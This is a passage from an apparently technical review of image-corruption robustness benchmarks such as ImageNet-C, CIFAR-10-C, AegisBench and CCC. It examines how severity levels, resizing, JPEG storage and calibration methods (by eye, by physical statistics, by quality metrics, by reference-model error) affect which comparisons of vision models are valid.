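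Measured accuracy also differs greatly. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) tested ordinarily trained networks on both datasets. At level 5 of the contrast corruption, accuracy fell from 95% to 85.7% for their CIFAR-10 network and from 75.9% to 9.7% for their ImageNet network, an Inception v3. The schedules explain only part of this gap, because ImageNet has 100 times as many classes and the networks differ. Inception v3 lost 22 percentage points even at level 3 of ImageNet-C, which keeps more contrast (20%) than level 5 of CIFAR-10-C (15%).

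A nominally milder setting can do more damage to a small picture than a harsher one does to a large picture. *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks* (2016) found no significant loss of accuracy on full-size ImageNet pictures between JPEG quality 100 and 20. All five CIFAR-10-C settings, from 80 to 40, fall within that range, yet the ordinary CIFAR-10 network tested by Ford and colleagues averaged 77.2% over them, 18 points below its clean accuracy. The likely reason is that JPEG works on blocks of 8 × 8 pixels whatever the size of the picture. A 224-pixel picture is 28 blocks wide, but a CIFAR-10 picture is only four blocks wide, so one of its blocks can contain an animal's whole head. There is a similar contrast with pixelation, since an ImageNet-C picture at level 5 still has 56 distinct pixels across, more than the 32 in an intact CIFAR-10 picture.

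"Level 5" therefore means different amounts of damage on the two datasets, although recent papers still use it as a common setting. *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025), a paper on models that adjust themselves while processing test images, uses level 5 throughout and calls its ImageNet-C setup consistent with its CIFAR setup. Level 5 is the harshest level on both, but its Gaussian noise has nearly four times the standard deviation on ImageNet-C. *SwordBench* leaves out level 5 of ImageNet-C on the grounds that it often hides the object. That reason would need checking again before anyone applied it to CIFAR-10-C.

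### Defocus blur on a 32-pixel picture

The small-image schedule for defocus blur sets the radius of the blurring disk to 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 pixels at the lower levels, but these values don't describe what the code does. A pixel's nearest neighbours are one pixel away, so all three disks contain only the central pixel, and averaging over them leaves the picture unchanged.

All the blur at levels 1 to 3 comes from the Gaussian anti-aliasing step, which spreads the weight of the single cell over a 3 × 3 grid. For a standard deviation s, the share that stays in the middle along one axis is

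$$w_0 = \frac{1}{1 + 2e^{-1/(2s^2)}}$$

and the share that stays on the original pixel in two dimensions is w₀². At level 1, s is 0.4, so w₀ is 0.92 and the pixel keeps 84% of its weight. The table also gives the spread of the finished blur, calculated as the standard deviation of its weights along one axis and expressed as a percentage of the picture's width.

| Level | Radius | Pixels in disk | s | Weight on original pixel | Spread, CIFAR-10-C | Spread, ImageNet-C |
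|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.4 | 84% | 0.89% | 0.68% |
| 2 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.5 | 62% | 1.44% | 0.91% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 | 45% | 1.80% | 1.36% |
| 4 | 1 | 5 | 0.2 | 20% | 1.98% | 1.78% |
| 5 | 1.5 | 9 | 0.1 | 11% | 2.55% | 2.25% |

At levels 4 and 5, the blur comes from the disk, and the anti-aliasing step has practically no effect. Level 5 is a plain average over a 3 × 3 square.

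At level 5, the blur radius is a similar share of the image width on both datasets, at 4.7% on CIFAR-10-C (1.5 of 32 pixels) and 4.5% on ImageNet-C (10 of 224). Relative to image width, the calculated spread of the blur is 11 to 59% wider on CIFAR-10-C at every level, even at level 1, where the listed radius is smaller (0.9% of the width against 1.3%). Gaussian noise is weaker on CIFAR-10-C at every level, so a CIFAR-10-C score averaged over all corruption types reflects relatively strong blur and weak noise.

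### Pixel units and the order of resizing

A blur with a fixed radius in pixels is weaker on a larger image. Ten pixels is 4.5% of the width of a 224-pixel image and 0.8% of a 1,280-pixel one. *AegisBench* avoids this by setting blur lengths relative to image size. The ImageNet-C functions are inconsistent. Defocus, motion, glass and Gaussian blur use pixels, zoom blur and pixelation use proportions, and the elastic transformation multiplies its parameters by the image width.

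Resizing a picture after corrupting it changes the strength of the corruption. For example, a photograph 448 pixels wide must be shrunk by half for a model that takes images 224 pixels wide. If the software shrinks the photograph first, then applies level 5 of defocus blur, the model receives an image with a blur radius of 10 pixels. If the software blurs first, shrinking reduces the radius to about 5 pixels, which is between levels 2 and 3.

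For noise, the shrinking method matters as well as the order. If clipping is ignored, averaging each 2 × 2 square into one pixel halves the standard deviation of independent noise, so level 5 drops from 0.38 to about 0.19, close to level 3. Nearest-neighbour shrinking keeps one pixel from each square, so the noise stays at 0.38.

Cropping can also alter a corruption. If the contrast function runs before the crop, the average it uses includes areas that the crop then cuts off. Zoom blur is strongest at the edges, so cropping afterward removes the most blurred areas.

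Some researchers design their tests to avoid these effects. *When Does Contrastive Visual Representation Learning Work?* (2021) resized images before degrading them, because reducing resolution by a fixed factor harms larger images less. *Explaining V1 Properties with a Biologically Constrained Deep Learning Architecture* (2023) tested models with 64-pixel inputs on Tiny ImageNet-C, because shrinking ImageNet-C images could have altered the corruptions and biased the results.

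Two models can also receive different strengths of blur from the same file if they resize it differently. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) proposes a related hypothesis for models that answer questions about pictures. Qwen2.5-VL, which can process a picture at several scales, may partly compensate for blur, while an encoder with a fixed input size, such as SigLIP-400M, may lose fine detail more readily. The models compared also differ in size and numerical precision, so running one model at several input sizes would be a cleaner test.

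### Noise added after normalisation

Most vision models don't take colour values between 0 and 1 directly. The software first normalises them by subtracting the average m of the colour channel and dividing by its standard deviation d:

$$z = \frac{x - m}{d}$$

Suppose a researcher adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to z. Converting the result back to the original scale multiplies the noise by d:

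$$m + d\,(z + 0.1\,n) = x + 0.1\,d\,n$$

For the red channel of ImageNet, d is about 0.229, so the noise has a standard deviation of 0.023 on the 0-to-1 scale, less than a third of ImageNet-C's level 1. Matching level 1 would take noise with a standard deviation of about 0.35 after normalisation, and matching level 5 about 1.66. Noise added after normalisation can push values below black or above full brightness unless the code clips them to the normalised equivalents of 0 and 1.

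Papers also give noise levels on the 0-to-255 scale. *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks* varied the standard deviation of the noise from 10 to 100, which is 0.04 to 0.39 on a 0-to-1 scale if the values refer to ordinary 8-bit pixels. A noise level such as 0.1 or 10 means little unless the paper also gives the scale.

### Stored and freshly corrupted pictures

Hendrycks and Dietterich applied light JPEG compression to the released files, so images that go straight from the corruption code to a model lack that compression. Ford and colleagues compared the released files with freshly corrupted images on two Inception v3 models, one trained on ordinary images and the other on images with added Gaussian noise (standard deviation up to 0.4). The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the five levels.

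| Corruption | Ordinary, fresh | Ordinary, stored | Noise-trained, fresh | Noise-trained, stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 40.3 | 36.6 | 67.5 | 40.3 |
| Shot noise | 38.7 | 34.3 | 67.5 | 38.8 |
| Impulse noise | 38.0 | 34.7 | 66.4 | 37.7 |
| Defocus blur | 40.3 | 31.1 | 43.4 | 32.9 |
| Glass blur | 26.4 | 19.3 | 39.4 | 29.8 |
| Zoom blur | 31.6 | 30.1 | 33.0 | 33.1 |

Training with noise raised accuracy under Gaussian noise by 27.2 percentage points on freshly corrupted images, but by only 3.7 points on the stored files. A researcher who tested only on the stored files would conclude that the training barely helped against the type of noise it used.

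The effect was extreme at level 5 of Gaussian noise, where a noise-trained Inception v3 classified 57% of fresh pictures correctly but only 10% of stored ones. In one example, the fresh and stored versions of a picture of a space shuttle look almost the same to a person, but the model classified the fresh one as a space shuttle with 99% confidence and the stored one as a submarine.

Ford and colleagues attribute the difference to compression artefacts. A plausible explanation is that the network had learned to ignore noise that varies independently from pixel to pixel, and JPEG changes the texture of that noise by rounding off the finest patterns. Light compression of a clean picture is probably not enough to cause such a loss, given the 2016 result on JPEG quality. However, the comparison is between downloaded files and a new run of the code, so differences in software may contribute to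 the gap.

The overall averages are harder to interpret than the individual rows. The ordinary network averaged 45.0% on fresh pictures and 38.8% on stored ones, but the fresh average leaves out motion blur, snow and frost because of problems installing the required software.

Storage also changes the size of the steps between levels, as their results for the contrast corruption show (accuracy in per cent).

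| Contrast level | Ordinary, fresh | Noise-trained, fresh | Ordinary, stored | Noise-trained, stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.2 | 66.5 | 62.5 | 63.9 |
| 2 | 63.4 | 60.6 | 55.6 | 57.3 |
| 3 | 53.9 | 47.6 | 42.0 | 42.4 |
| 4 | 30.7 | 17.3 | 16.2 | 13.1 |
| 5 | 9.7 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 2.1 |

In relative terms, the ordinary network's accuracy was 8% lower on the stored files than on fresh pictures at level 1, and 66% lower at level 5. The larger drop at level 5 is consistent with JPEG rounding doing more harm to faint differences.

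The file format also changes which network does better. For contrast, the ordinary network leads at all five levels on fresh pictures, but the noise-trained network leads at levels 1 to 3 on stored ones. Fog gives the same pattern. The noise-trained network's leads are at most 1.7 points, and at level 3 they are only 0.4 points for contrast and 0.1 for fog. Someone testing only on fresh pictures would conclude that noise training makes a network worse at low contrast, but the stored pictures show little harm until level 4.

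Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, dealt with the problem by scoring the stored and fresh versions separately. They tested 204 ImageNet models under 38 corruptions, but only 20 are distinct types, since 18 appear in both versions. The fresh versions run on the group's own GPU code, so a gap between the two scores could come from the new code as well as from compression.

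The ImageNet-C project notes, as reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Corruption and Perturbation Robustness*, state a strong preference for the stored files because everyone then tests on identical pictures. That is a good reason to use them for a public leaderboard. However, the files use lossy compression, so a score for "Gaussian noise" measures how a model handles noise and compression together. CIFAR-10-C doesn't have this problem because its files store the pixel values without lossy compression.

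### Differences between software versions

TensorFlow, a machine learning library, provides code that builds its own 224-pixel edition of ImageNet-C from the original photographs. The code fixes the random numbers, so building the dataset twice with the same version should give the same pictures. The notes for version 3.1.0 list missing corruption types and fixes to the file encoding and the order of cropping and resizing. Both fixes involve the kinds of change discussed above, but the notes don't include how much they altered the pictures or any model's score. Results from the first version, 0.0.1, may therefore not be comparable with later ones.

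The *imagecorruptions* package, by Rusak and Mitzkus, extends the original ImageNet-C code to pictures of any dimensions and to greyscale pictures. The package notes don't mention rescaling the parameters. If the blur radii keep their ImageNet-C values, level 5 defocus blur is much weaker, relative to the size of the picture, on a wide street scene than on a 224-pixel picture.

Rusak and Mitzkus also removed Wand, the image library used for the original motion blur, and wrote a replacement. The developers of yamle separately did the same. At least three implementations are therefore called motion blur, and the same parameter values may produce different images in each.

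Copying a schedule into new software doesn't always give a working corruption. The yamle code lists frost settings for images wider than 64 pixels but stops with an error when they are used. Its fog function needs a width that is a power of two, so it works at 256 pixels and fails at 224. The original glass blur moves pixels one after another, so a later move can pick up the result of an earlier one, while yamle's faster version moves them all at once within each pass.

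Because of such differences, a new method needs to be compared with a baseline measured using the same software. The leaderboard in the project notes lists a mean corruption error of 76.7% for an ordinary ResNet-50, a standard network, and 74.3% for a method called Patch Uniform, an apparent improvement of 2.4 points. Patch Uniform's developers measured 80.6% for their own ResNet-50, which makes the improvement 6.3 points. The notes give no reason for the difference between the two baselines, which could come from training as easily as from testing.

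### Whether small pictures predict results on large ones

Hendrycks and Dietterich warned in 2018 that results on 32-pixel images did not predict robustness on larger ones. They gave no numbers, so it is unclear how badly the prediction failed or for which corruptions.

Ford and colleagues' shot noise results suggest that file format matters as well as image size. Training with Gaussian noise of up to 0.4 raised accuracy under shot noise by 25 points on CIFAR-10-C and 29 points on freshly corrupted ImageNet images, but by only 4.5 points on the stored ImageNet-C files, which are JPEG-compressed. For this method and corruption, the result on small images was a good guide to the result on large images without JPEG compression, but not to the official ImageNet-C result.

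## How designers choose the parameter values

Hendrycks and Dietterich published their parameter values but no rule for choosing them, so anyone who adds a corruption or builds a new benchmark has to find one. Since 2019, designers have judged the images by eye, tied the levels to a physical quantity or an image measurement, matched an image quality metric, or matched the errors of a reference model (a fixed network used for comparison). These methods keep different things equal, so the choice of method determines which scores a reader can sensibly compare.

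### Judging by eye

The simplest rule is that a corruption must be strong enough to make networks fail but weak enough that a person can still recognise the picture. In *MNIST-C*, Mu and Gilmer (2019) applied this rule to MNIST, a set of small black-and-white images of handwritten digits. They collected 31 corruptions with adjustable strengths and tuned each one until convolutional networks, the standard image classifiers of the time, lost accuracy while the digit stayed readable, which they judged by eye. They kept 15 that seemed realistic and made networks fail in different ways. Each has a single strength, so MNIST-C has no severity levels.

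An ordinary network classified 99.2% of the clean digits correctly. Under the corruptions, its accuracy ranged from 98.3% for shot noise to 56.3% for shifting the digit within the frame. The paper reports a mean of 91.2%, but the listed accuracies average to that figure only if the clean images are included. Over the 15 corruptions alone, the mean is 90.7%, so the error rate is 9.3%, about 12 times the rate on clean digits. Two corruptions, shifting the digit and applying a filter that leaves only outlines, account for 55% of the errors. Gentler settings for those two would have made the same network look far more robust.

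Choosing parameter values by eye doesn't make corruptions even roughly equal in difficulty, and a setting that is mild for one network can be severe for another. With the brightness corruption, the ordinary network's accuracy was 97.3%, but a network trained against adversarial attacks fell to 10.4%, about the same as guessing among ten digits. With a stripe down the middle of the image, the ordinary network scored 91.5%, while ABS, a model that works by generating digits, scored 24.4%.

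The readability limit is also loose. Mu and Gilmer report no accuracy for human volunteers, and they say that most of the ordinary network's mistakes are on images a person would find easy, so the rest may be on harder images. Designers also judge readability differently, as the disagreement over level 5 of ImageNet-C shows.

### Physical units and image statistics

A designer can instead define each level by a physical unit that describes the cause of the damage, such as how much light reaches the camera, or by an image statistic that describes the result, such as average brightness. Vinaykumar and Kamasani use both in AegisBench, their drone search benchmark. They model nine conditions found in floods, wildfires, storms and the aftermath of earthquakes, at three levels each. For each condition, they name a statistic and specify whether it must rise or fall as the level increases.

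| Condition | Statistic | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun glare on water | Share of saturated pixels | 0.012 | 0.018 | 0.190 |
| Muddy water | Contrast | 0.110 | 0.070 | 0.038 |
| Standing water | Share of the picture covered | 0.083 | 0.224 | 0.392 |
| Smoke | Contrast | 0.117 | 0.078 | 0.048 |
| Dust | Contrast | 0.109 | 0.072 | 0.049 |
| Motion blur | Edge strength | 0.076 | 0.057 | 0.047 |
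| Low light | Average brightness | 0.236 | 0.153 | 0.118 |
| Rain | Streaks per million pixels (a setting) | 120 | 350 | 800 |

The ninth condition, firelight, raises the ratio of red to blue. Contrast here means root-mean-square contrast, which measures how widely a picture's brightness values spread around their average.

Software checks the order of the levels by measuring each statistic on the same 20 photographs from HERIDAL, a collection of high-altitude pictures of wilderness, and testing whether the average moves in the declared direction from level 1 to level 3. Eight of the nine conditions pass. The ninth, rain, has no usable statistic, because the streaks add edges to the picture while the haze of rain behind them blurs edges away. Vinaykumar and Kamasani instead made every rain setting stronger at each level and inspected the pictures.

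This check is better than judging by eye because anyone can rerun it and find an error. But it covers only the average over 20 photographs, so a single photograph can show the opposite trend, and it doesn't limit the size of the steps between levels. The share of pixels saturated by glare rises by 0.007 from level 1 to level 2 and by 0.171 from level 2 to level 3. The drop in detection is similarly uneven. On HERIDAL, the recall of the detector YOLOv11 (the share of people it finds) falls from 0.739 at level 1 to 0.733 at level 2 and 0.653 at level 3. Faster R-CNN, an older design, does slightly better at level 2 than at level 1, but the difference is much smaller than the statistical uncertainty.

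Physical units make a level easier to interpret. The low-light condition multiplies the incoming light by 0.33, 0.13 and 0.045. Photographers count such losses in stops, each of which halves the light:

$$\text{stops lost} = \log_2 \frac{1}{\text{gain}}$$

The three levels therefore lose 1.60, 2.94 and 4.47 stops, and Vinaykumar and Kamasani describe the last as a dim dusk. From level 1 to level 3 the light falls by a factor of 7.3, but the image's average brightness only halves, largely because image files store brightness on a compressed scale.

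The benchmark's designers chose severity levels that run from mild to severe, without fitting them to measurements from real disasters. In one check against real darkness, YOLOv11 found 2 of 759 people in 300 night photographs, a recall of 0.003. On synthetic low light, its recall was 0.007 at level 2 and zero at level 3. The similar recall is at most weak evidence that these levels resemble real darkness, because the night photographs show lit city streets and the detector had trained on staged rescue scenes in open country.

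An ordered schedule is good for testing whether training on mild damage helps with severe damage. When Vinaykumar and Kamasani fine-tuned their detectors on levels 1 and 2 of low light, recall at level 3 rose from zero to 0.188 for YOLOv11, 0.121 for Faster R-CNN and 0.059 for RT-DETR, a transformer-based detector. This test only requires level 3 to be darker than the training levels.

### Equal contrast, unequal difficulty

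It is tempting to go further and treat two corruptions with the same statistic as equally hard. Smoke and dust in AegisBench show why this fails. Both use the standard optical model of haze,

$$I = Jt + A(1 - t)$$

where J is the clear scene, t is the share of its light that gets through, and A is the colour of the haze. At level 3, smoke lets through 25% of the light on average and dust 24%. Their contrast is almost the same as well, but smoke is much the milder of the two. On SARD, the benchmark's other photo collection, YOLOv11 finds 39.1% of the people in smoke and 5.8% in dust.

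The contrast values come from HERIDAL, so recall on HERIDAL is the fairer comparison. The table shows this recall at level 3 and also includes muddy water, whose statistic is contrast too.

| Condition | Contrast | Faster R-CNN | RT-DETR | YOLOv11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | – | 0.745 | 0.792 | 0.769 |
| Smoke | 0.0475 | 0.148 | 0.320 | 0.407 |
| Dust | 0.0489 | 0.098 | 0.071 | 0.104 |
| Muddy water | 0.0378 | 0.024 | 0.042 | 0.163 |

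YOLOv11 finds about four times as many people in smoke as in dust, while Faster R-CNN finds only one and a half times as many. Muddy water has the lowest contrast and is the hardest condition for Faster R-CNN and RT-DETR, but YOLOv11 does better in it than in dust. No conversion factor could put these conditions on one scale for all three detectors.

Dust was harder than smoke in all 18 comparisons across detectors, collections and levels, so the difference is real, but its cause is unknown. The simulated dust is brown rather than grey, patchier than the smoke, and overlaid with coarse grain. Vinaykumar and Kamasani suggest swapping only the two colours to test whether colour is responsible.

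Lengths cause a similar problem. AegisBench sets its motion blur length per 1,000 pixels of the picture's longer side (9, 17 and 25 pixels at the three levels), so that the streak at each level is always the same fraction of that side. At level 3, the streak is 100 pixels long on a HERIDAL photograph 4,000 pixels wide and 16 pixels long on a SARD photograph 640 pixels wide. But most people in both collections have bounding boxes between 32 × 32 and 96 × 96 pixels in area, so the HERIDAL streak is longer than a typical person and the SARD streak is much shorter.

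YOLOv11's recall at that level is 0.003 on HERIDAL and 0.478 on SARD. With rain, whose streaks also scale with the frame, its recall is 0.056 on HERIDAL and 0.855 on SARD. A reader who overlooks this scaling might conclude that blur and rain are far worse when the drone flies high. The obvious control is to scale the lengths to the size of the people, but nobody has run it on these data. Conditions that change only colour or intensity transfer better between the collections. At glare level 3, for instance, YOLOv11's recall is 0.653 on one and 0.666 on the other.

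### Matching an image quality metric

Some designers start from an existing schedule and adjust a new corruption until it does the same amount of measured damage. *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation* (Kar, Yeo and colleagues, 2022) does this for those of its 20 corruptions that have a counterpart in ImageNet-C. Most of the 20 use the scene's three-dimensional layout. The motion blur, for example, smears nearby objects more than distant ones, as a moving camera does, whereas ImageNet-C's smears the whole picture equally.

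They matched the structural similarity index (SSIM), an image quality metric that compares small patches of the original x and the degraded picture y:

$$\text{SSIM}(x,y) = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y + C_1)(2\sigma_{xy} + C_2)}{(\mu_x^2 + \mu_y^2 + C_1)(\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2 + C_2)}$$

Here μ is the average brightness of a patch, σ² is its variance, and σ with both subscripts is the covariance of the two patches. The small constants C₁ and C₂ prevent division by zero. Identical patches score 1, and a picture's score is the average over its patches.

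For a corruption with a counterpart in ImageNet-C, Kar and colleagues set the new strength θ at each level s so that the average SSIM over all n pictures equals that of the old corruption c:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \text{SSIM}\big(x_i,\, T_{\theta_s}(x_i)\big) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \text{SSIM}\big(x_i,\, c_s(x_i)\big)$$

T is the new corruption. Without this step, the designers say, the new levels would not correspond to the old ones. For corruptions with no counterpart, they raised the strength from level to level while keeping SSIM in a range similar to the others, a much looser standard. For changes of viewpoint, occlusion and object size, they smoothly varied a parameter such as the camera's angle, without calibrating it. The calibrated part of the dataset applies 14 corruptions at five levels to 16,000 photographs, which gives about 1.1 million images.

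Matching copies the old schedule, including its faults. If two levels of an ImageNet-C corruption are close together in SSIM, the corresponding levels of the new version will be too. The match also holds only on average over one set of photographs, in this case Taskonomy, which shows the insides of buildings. In Kar and colleagues' version of fog, for example, the share of light that gets through falls exponentially with distance, so a fog that lets through 67% of the light from an object 2 metres away lets through only 13.5% from one at 10 metres. A fog setting matched on rooms could be much too thick for landscapes.

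Nor does equal SSIM mean equal damage to the object that a network has to recognise. Suppose noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 falls on a picture with values from 0 to 1. Leaving aside clipping and the small constants, the noise adds its variance to the patch and leaves the covariance alone, so the SSIM is about

$$\frac{2\sigma_x^2}{2\sigma_x^2 + 0.2^2}$$

A strongly textured patch with a standard deviation of 0.2 scores 0.67, and a smooth one with a standard deviation of 0.05 scores 0.11. Noise on an empty sky can therefore lower the score of a picture whose subject is still clear.

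In *Classification robustness to common optical aberrations*, Müller, Braun and Keuper (2023) wanted to know whether the shape of a blur matters when its strength stays the same. Their benchmark, OpticsBench, simulates faults of real lenses, such as astigmatism and coma, which spread a point of light into crosses, comets and other uneven shapes. ImageNet-C's defocus blur spreads it into a uniform disk. To make the blurs equally strong, they matched them on several metrics at once.

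They matched each lens fault to the disk at each of the five levels. They started with a guess at the size of the distortion, changed it in steps of 0.1 wavelengths of light, and kept the best overall fit. They judged the fit partly by the modulation transfer function (MTF), which gives the share of contrast that survives a blur as the photographed pattern gets finer. They compared the area under that curve, and the fineness at which half the contrast is left, along four directions. They also measured SSIM and PSNR between the blur shapes and between blurred test charts of 224 × 224 pixels. Eight kinds of distortion at five levels gave 40 matched blurs.

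In tests of 70 networks, accuracy still varied strongly from one matched blur to another, and the pattern differed between networks. At level 5 of astigmatism, a standard ResNet-50 lost almost 65 percentage points, and a version trained with the augmentation method DeepAugment lost 52. In another experiment, training a ResNeXt-50 on the lens blurs, using a 100-class version of ImageNet, raised its accuracy by 21.7 points on average. The gain was smallest on the disk-shaped blur, which the training had left out, and this suggests that the matched blurs are not interchangeable for a network.

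Müller and colleagues conclude that the disk is a poor substitute for real lens faults. Part of the variation could come from the matching, though, since the best overall fit across many metrics may not match any of them exactly. The lens blurs also affect red, green and blue differently, while the disk blurs all three equally. Because the schedule comes from ImageNet-C, its upper levels are stronger than the blur a real lens produces across a whole picture. Müller and colleagues call these levels an upper bound and note that very small objects, such as distant pedestrians, may still be blurred that severely.

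### Whether quality metrics predict accuracy

Matching corruptions by a quality metric would make them equally difficult if the metric predicted how well networks perform. *A Causal Framework for Aligning Image Quality Metrics and Deep Neural Network Robustness* (Drenkow and Unberath, 2025) argues that there is no general reason to expect that it does. The metric and the network each process the image without using the other's output, so the metric's score and the network's accuracy will change together only if they depend on the same features of the image. Metric designers usually tune quality metrics to agree with human ratings of how good a picture looks, and those ratings may depend on different features from the ones networks use.

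They tested the idea on all 75 combinations of corruption and level in ImageNet-C, using three networks and four metrics. The rank correlation between the average quality score and the average accuracy ranged from 0.007 to 0.429 in absolute value, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. The score was little better than chance at predicting whether a network would classify a single image correctly, with a best result of 0.599 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

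This is good evidence against the four metrics tested, but all four are no-reference metrics, which score a picture without using the original. The experiments did not include metrics that compare a picture with its original, such as SSIM and PSNR. The causal argument does extend to such metrics, but it shows only that a correlation is not guaranteed. Some correlation is still likely within a single corruption, since adding noise to a picture generally lowers both its PSNR and a network's accuracy.

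Figures from earlier studies suggest that PSNR fails to match difficulty across corruptions. On fresh images, the ordinary Inception v3 tested by Ford and colleagues had the same average accuracy under Gaussian noise and defocus blur. Becker and colleagues measured an average PSNR of 16.2 dB across the five levels of that noise, but never less than 20.7 dB for the blur. The two groups used different photographs, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of at least 4.5 dB. A designer who matched the two corruptions by PSNR would have to make the blur much stronger, which would make it much harder for this network than the noise.

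Drenkow and Unberath propose a new metric that draws on the classification task and report that it correlates more strongly with accuracy. Using this metric brings the method closer to measuring difficulty directly with a network.

### Matching a reference model's error

A designer who wants equal difficulty can run a network on the corrupted images and adjust the strengths until the network makes the desired number of errors. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, used this method to build ImageNet-C-bar, a second test set with corruptions unlike those in ImageNet-C. They suspected that popular training methods did well on ImageNet-C because the images used in training happened to resemble its corruptions. Lower accuracy on the new corruptions would support this explanation only if the new set were no harder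 in general.

They began with 30 new corruptions at ten strengths each, all mild enough for a person to interpret the picture. For each corruption, they formed groups of five strengths at which a baseline network's errors were spread roughly as in ImageNet-C. They then assembled 100,000 candidate test sets, each with ten corruptions and one group of strengths per corruption, and admitted a candidate only if the baseline's average error on it was within 1% of its error on ImageNet-C. They used a network's internal representation of the images to find which ten corruptions from these candidates differed most from ImageNet-C. Among the candidates made up of those ten, they chose the one whose error was closest to that of ImageNet-C.

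The finished set, ImageNet-C-bar, closely matches ImageNet-C in average difficulty. The baseline, a ResNet-50 with ordinary training, gets 58.1% of images wrong on ImageNet-C and 57.7% on ImageNet-C-bar. Difficulty varies widely between individual corruptions, with a baseline error of 32.4% on the easiest type and 84.7% on a pattern of concentric waves. The table compares the two sets for other training methods and for networks whose robustness does not come mainly from altered training images.

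| Network | Error on ImageNet-C (%) | Error on ImageNet-C-bar (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 58.1 | 57.7 | −0.4 |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | +0.7 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | +3.2 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | +7.3 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | +7.3 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 55.7 | 53.4 | −2.3 |
| Small vision transformer | 44.5 | 41.1 | −3.4 |
| Weakly supervised ResNeXt-101 | 38.1 | 39.2 | +1.1 |

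Patch Gaussian, which trains on images with square patches of noise, ties with AugMix on ImageNet-C but falls 4.2 points behind it on the new set. Mintun and colleagues reasonably take its rise in error as a sign that much of its advantage was specific to ImageNet-C, since the baseline's error hardly changed. The last three rows show the limits of this argument, because the small transformer does 3.4 points better on the new set even though the two sets are equally hard for the baseline. Patch Gaussian's change of 7.3 points is clearly larger than that variation, but AutoAugment's 0.7 could easily be an accident of calibration.

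Designers can also calibrate severity more finely, so that difficulty stays steady throughout a test. *RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) does this to test networks that keep adjusting themselves as test images arrive. Some of these networks gradually get worse, and a drop in accuracy is hard to interpret if the images also become harder. The paper's benchmark, Continuously Changing Corruptions (CCC), shifts slowly from one corruption to another while trying to keep the accuracy of an unadjusted ResNet-50 constant.

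They first split the ImageNet-C levels into steps of 0.25 by interpolating the parameter values, which gives 21 settings from 0 to 5. They apply two corruptions to each picture, one after the other. With 15 choices for the first corruption and 14 for the second, there are 210 ordered pairs, each with 21 × 21 combinations of strength. They ran the ResNet-50 on 5,000 images for every combination:

$$210 \times 21 \times 21 \times 5{,}000 \approx 463 \text{ million images}$$

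The result is a map of accuracy for each pair of corruptions. The benchmark starts with only the first corruption and ends with only the second. Each step either lowers the first corruption's severity or raises the second's, by 0.25. An algorithm picks the route whose average accuracy is closest to a target. The targets are 34% for CCC-Easy, 17% for CCC-Medium and 2% for CCC-Hard.

On the full benchmark, the unadjusted ResNet-50 averaged 34.1%, 17.3% and 1.5% accuracy, close to the targets. Accuracy can still vary along a route, especially in CCC-Hard. Every route there has 41 points, the most the grid allows, so it starts at level 5 of one corruption alone and ends at level 5 of another alone. The same ResNet-50 averages 18.0% over the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C at level 5, so the ends of the routes must be much easier than the target on average, and the middles harder.

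### Why matching to a reference model is circular

Calibrating by error hides differences in how well the reference model handles each corruption. If a designer has tuned fog and noise until the model gets 17% right under each, its equal scores don't show whether it copes better with fog or with noise. The settings also depend on the reference model's weaknesses, because a corruption it handles badly reaches the target at a milder setting than one it handles well. A network with the opposite strengths and weaknesses would do very well on the first corruption and very badly on the second.

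In the results of Ford and colleagues, for example, Gaussian noise and defocus blur were equally hard for the ordinary network, as they would be if someone had calibrated them to match. But the network trained on noise scored 24 points higher under the noise than under the blur.

CCC shows the same effect between architectures. Press and colleagues tested nine unadjusted networks on CCC-Medium, which has a target accuracy of 17%, and the networks scored between 12.2% and 47.8%. A vision transformer, ViT-B/16, scored 42.0% on CCC-Medium and 22.0% on CCC-Hard, so it did better on the hard set than the ResNet-50 did on the medium one. Labels such as "medium" and "hard" therefore describe difficulty for the ResNet-50, and a reader who applies them to another network may badly misjudge how close that network is to failing.

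A calibration also becomes outdated as its reference model does. Hendrycks and Dietterich used AlexNet as the reference for their scores. By 2023, Press and colleagues considered AlexNet less relevant and replaced it with the ResNet-50, which dates from 2016. *RDumb++* (2026), a paper on when a self-adjusting network should reset itself, still tests on CCC-Medium with a ResNet-50. That keeps the intended difficulty but doesn't show whether the results carry over to newer networks. Gains on the ResNet-50 don't always carry over. For example, EATA, an earlier adjustment method, raised the ResNet-50's accuracy on CCC-Medium from 17.3% to 35.4% but lowered the transformer's from 42.0% to 38.5%.

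Recalibrating the parameters for each generation of networks would keep the difficulty matched to current networks, but it would change the images, so scores from the old and new versions would not be comparable. Fixed physical settings avoid that problem because they aren't based on any network, but they don't let designers control the difficulty.

### Which comparisons each method permits

All four methods let a researcher compare networks on the same corrupted images. They differ in what else the level numbers can support.

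| Method | What it keeps equal or in order | Comparison it permits | Comparison it does not permit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement by eye | The designer can still recognise the object | How many recognisable pictures each network gets wrong | Which corruption is harder, or how far apart two levels are |
| Physical unit or image statistic | The order of strengths within one corruption | Mild against severe settings of that corruption, or a setting against a real condition measured in the same unit | Two corruptions with the same statistic, or pictures whose objects differ in size |
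| Image quality metric | Average measured distortion on one set of pictures | Two kinds of damage at the same measured distortion | Two corruptions as equally hard for a network |
| Reference model's error | The reference model's average accuracy | How another network's error changes between two sets that are equally hard for the reference | Which corruption is harder for the reference, or equal difficulty for any other network |

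## Whether a higher level is harder for the model

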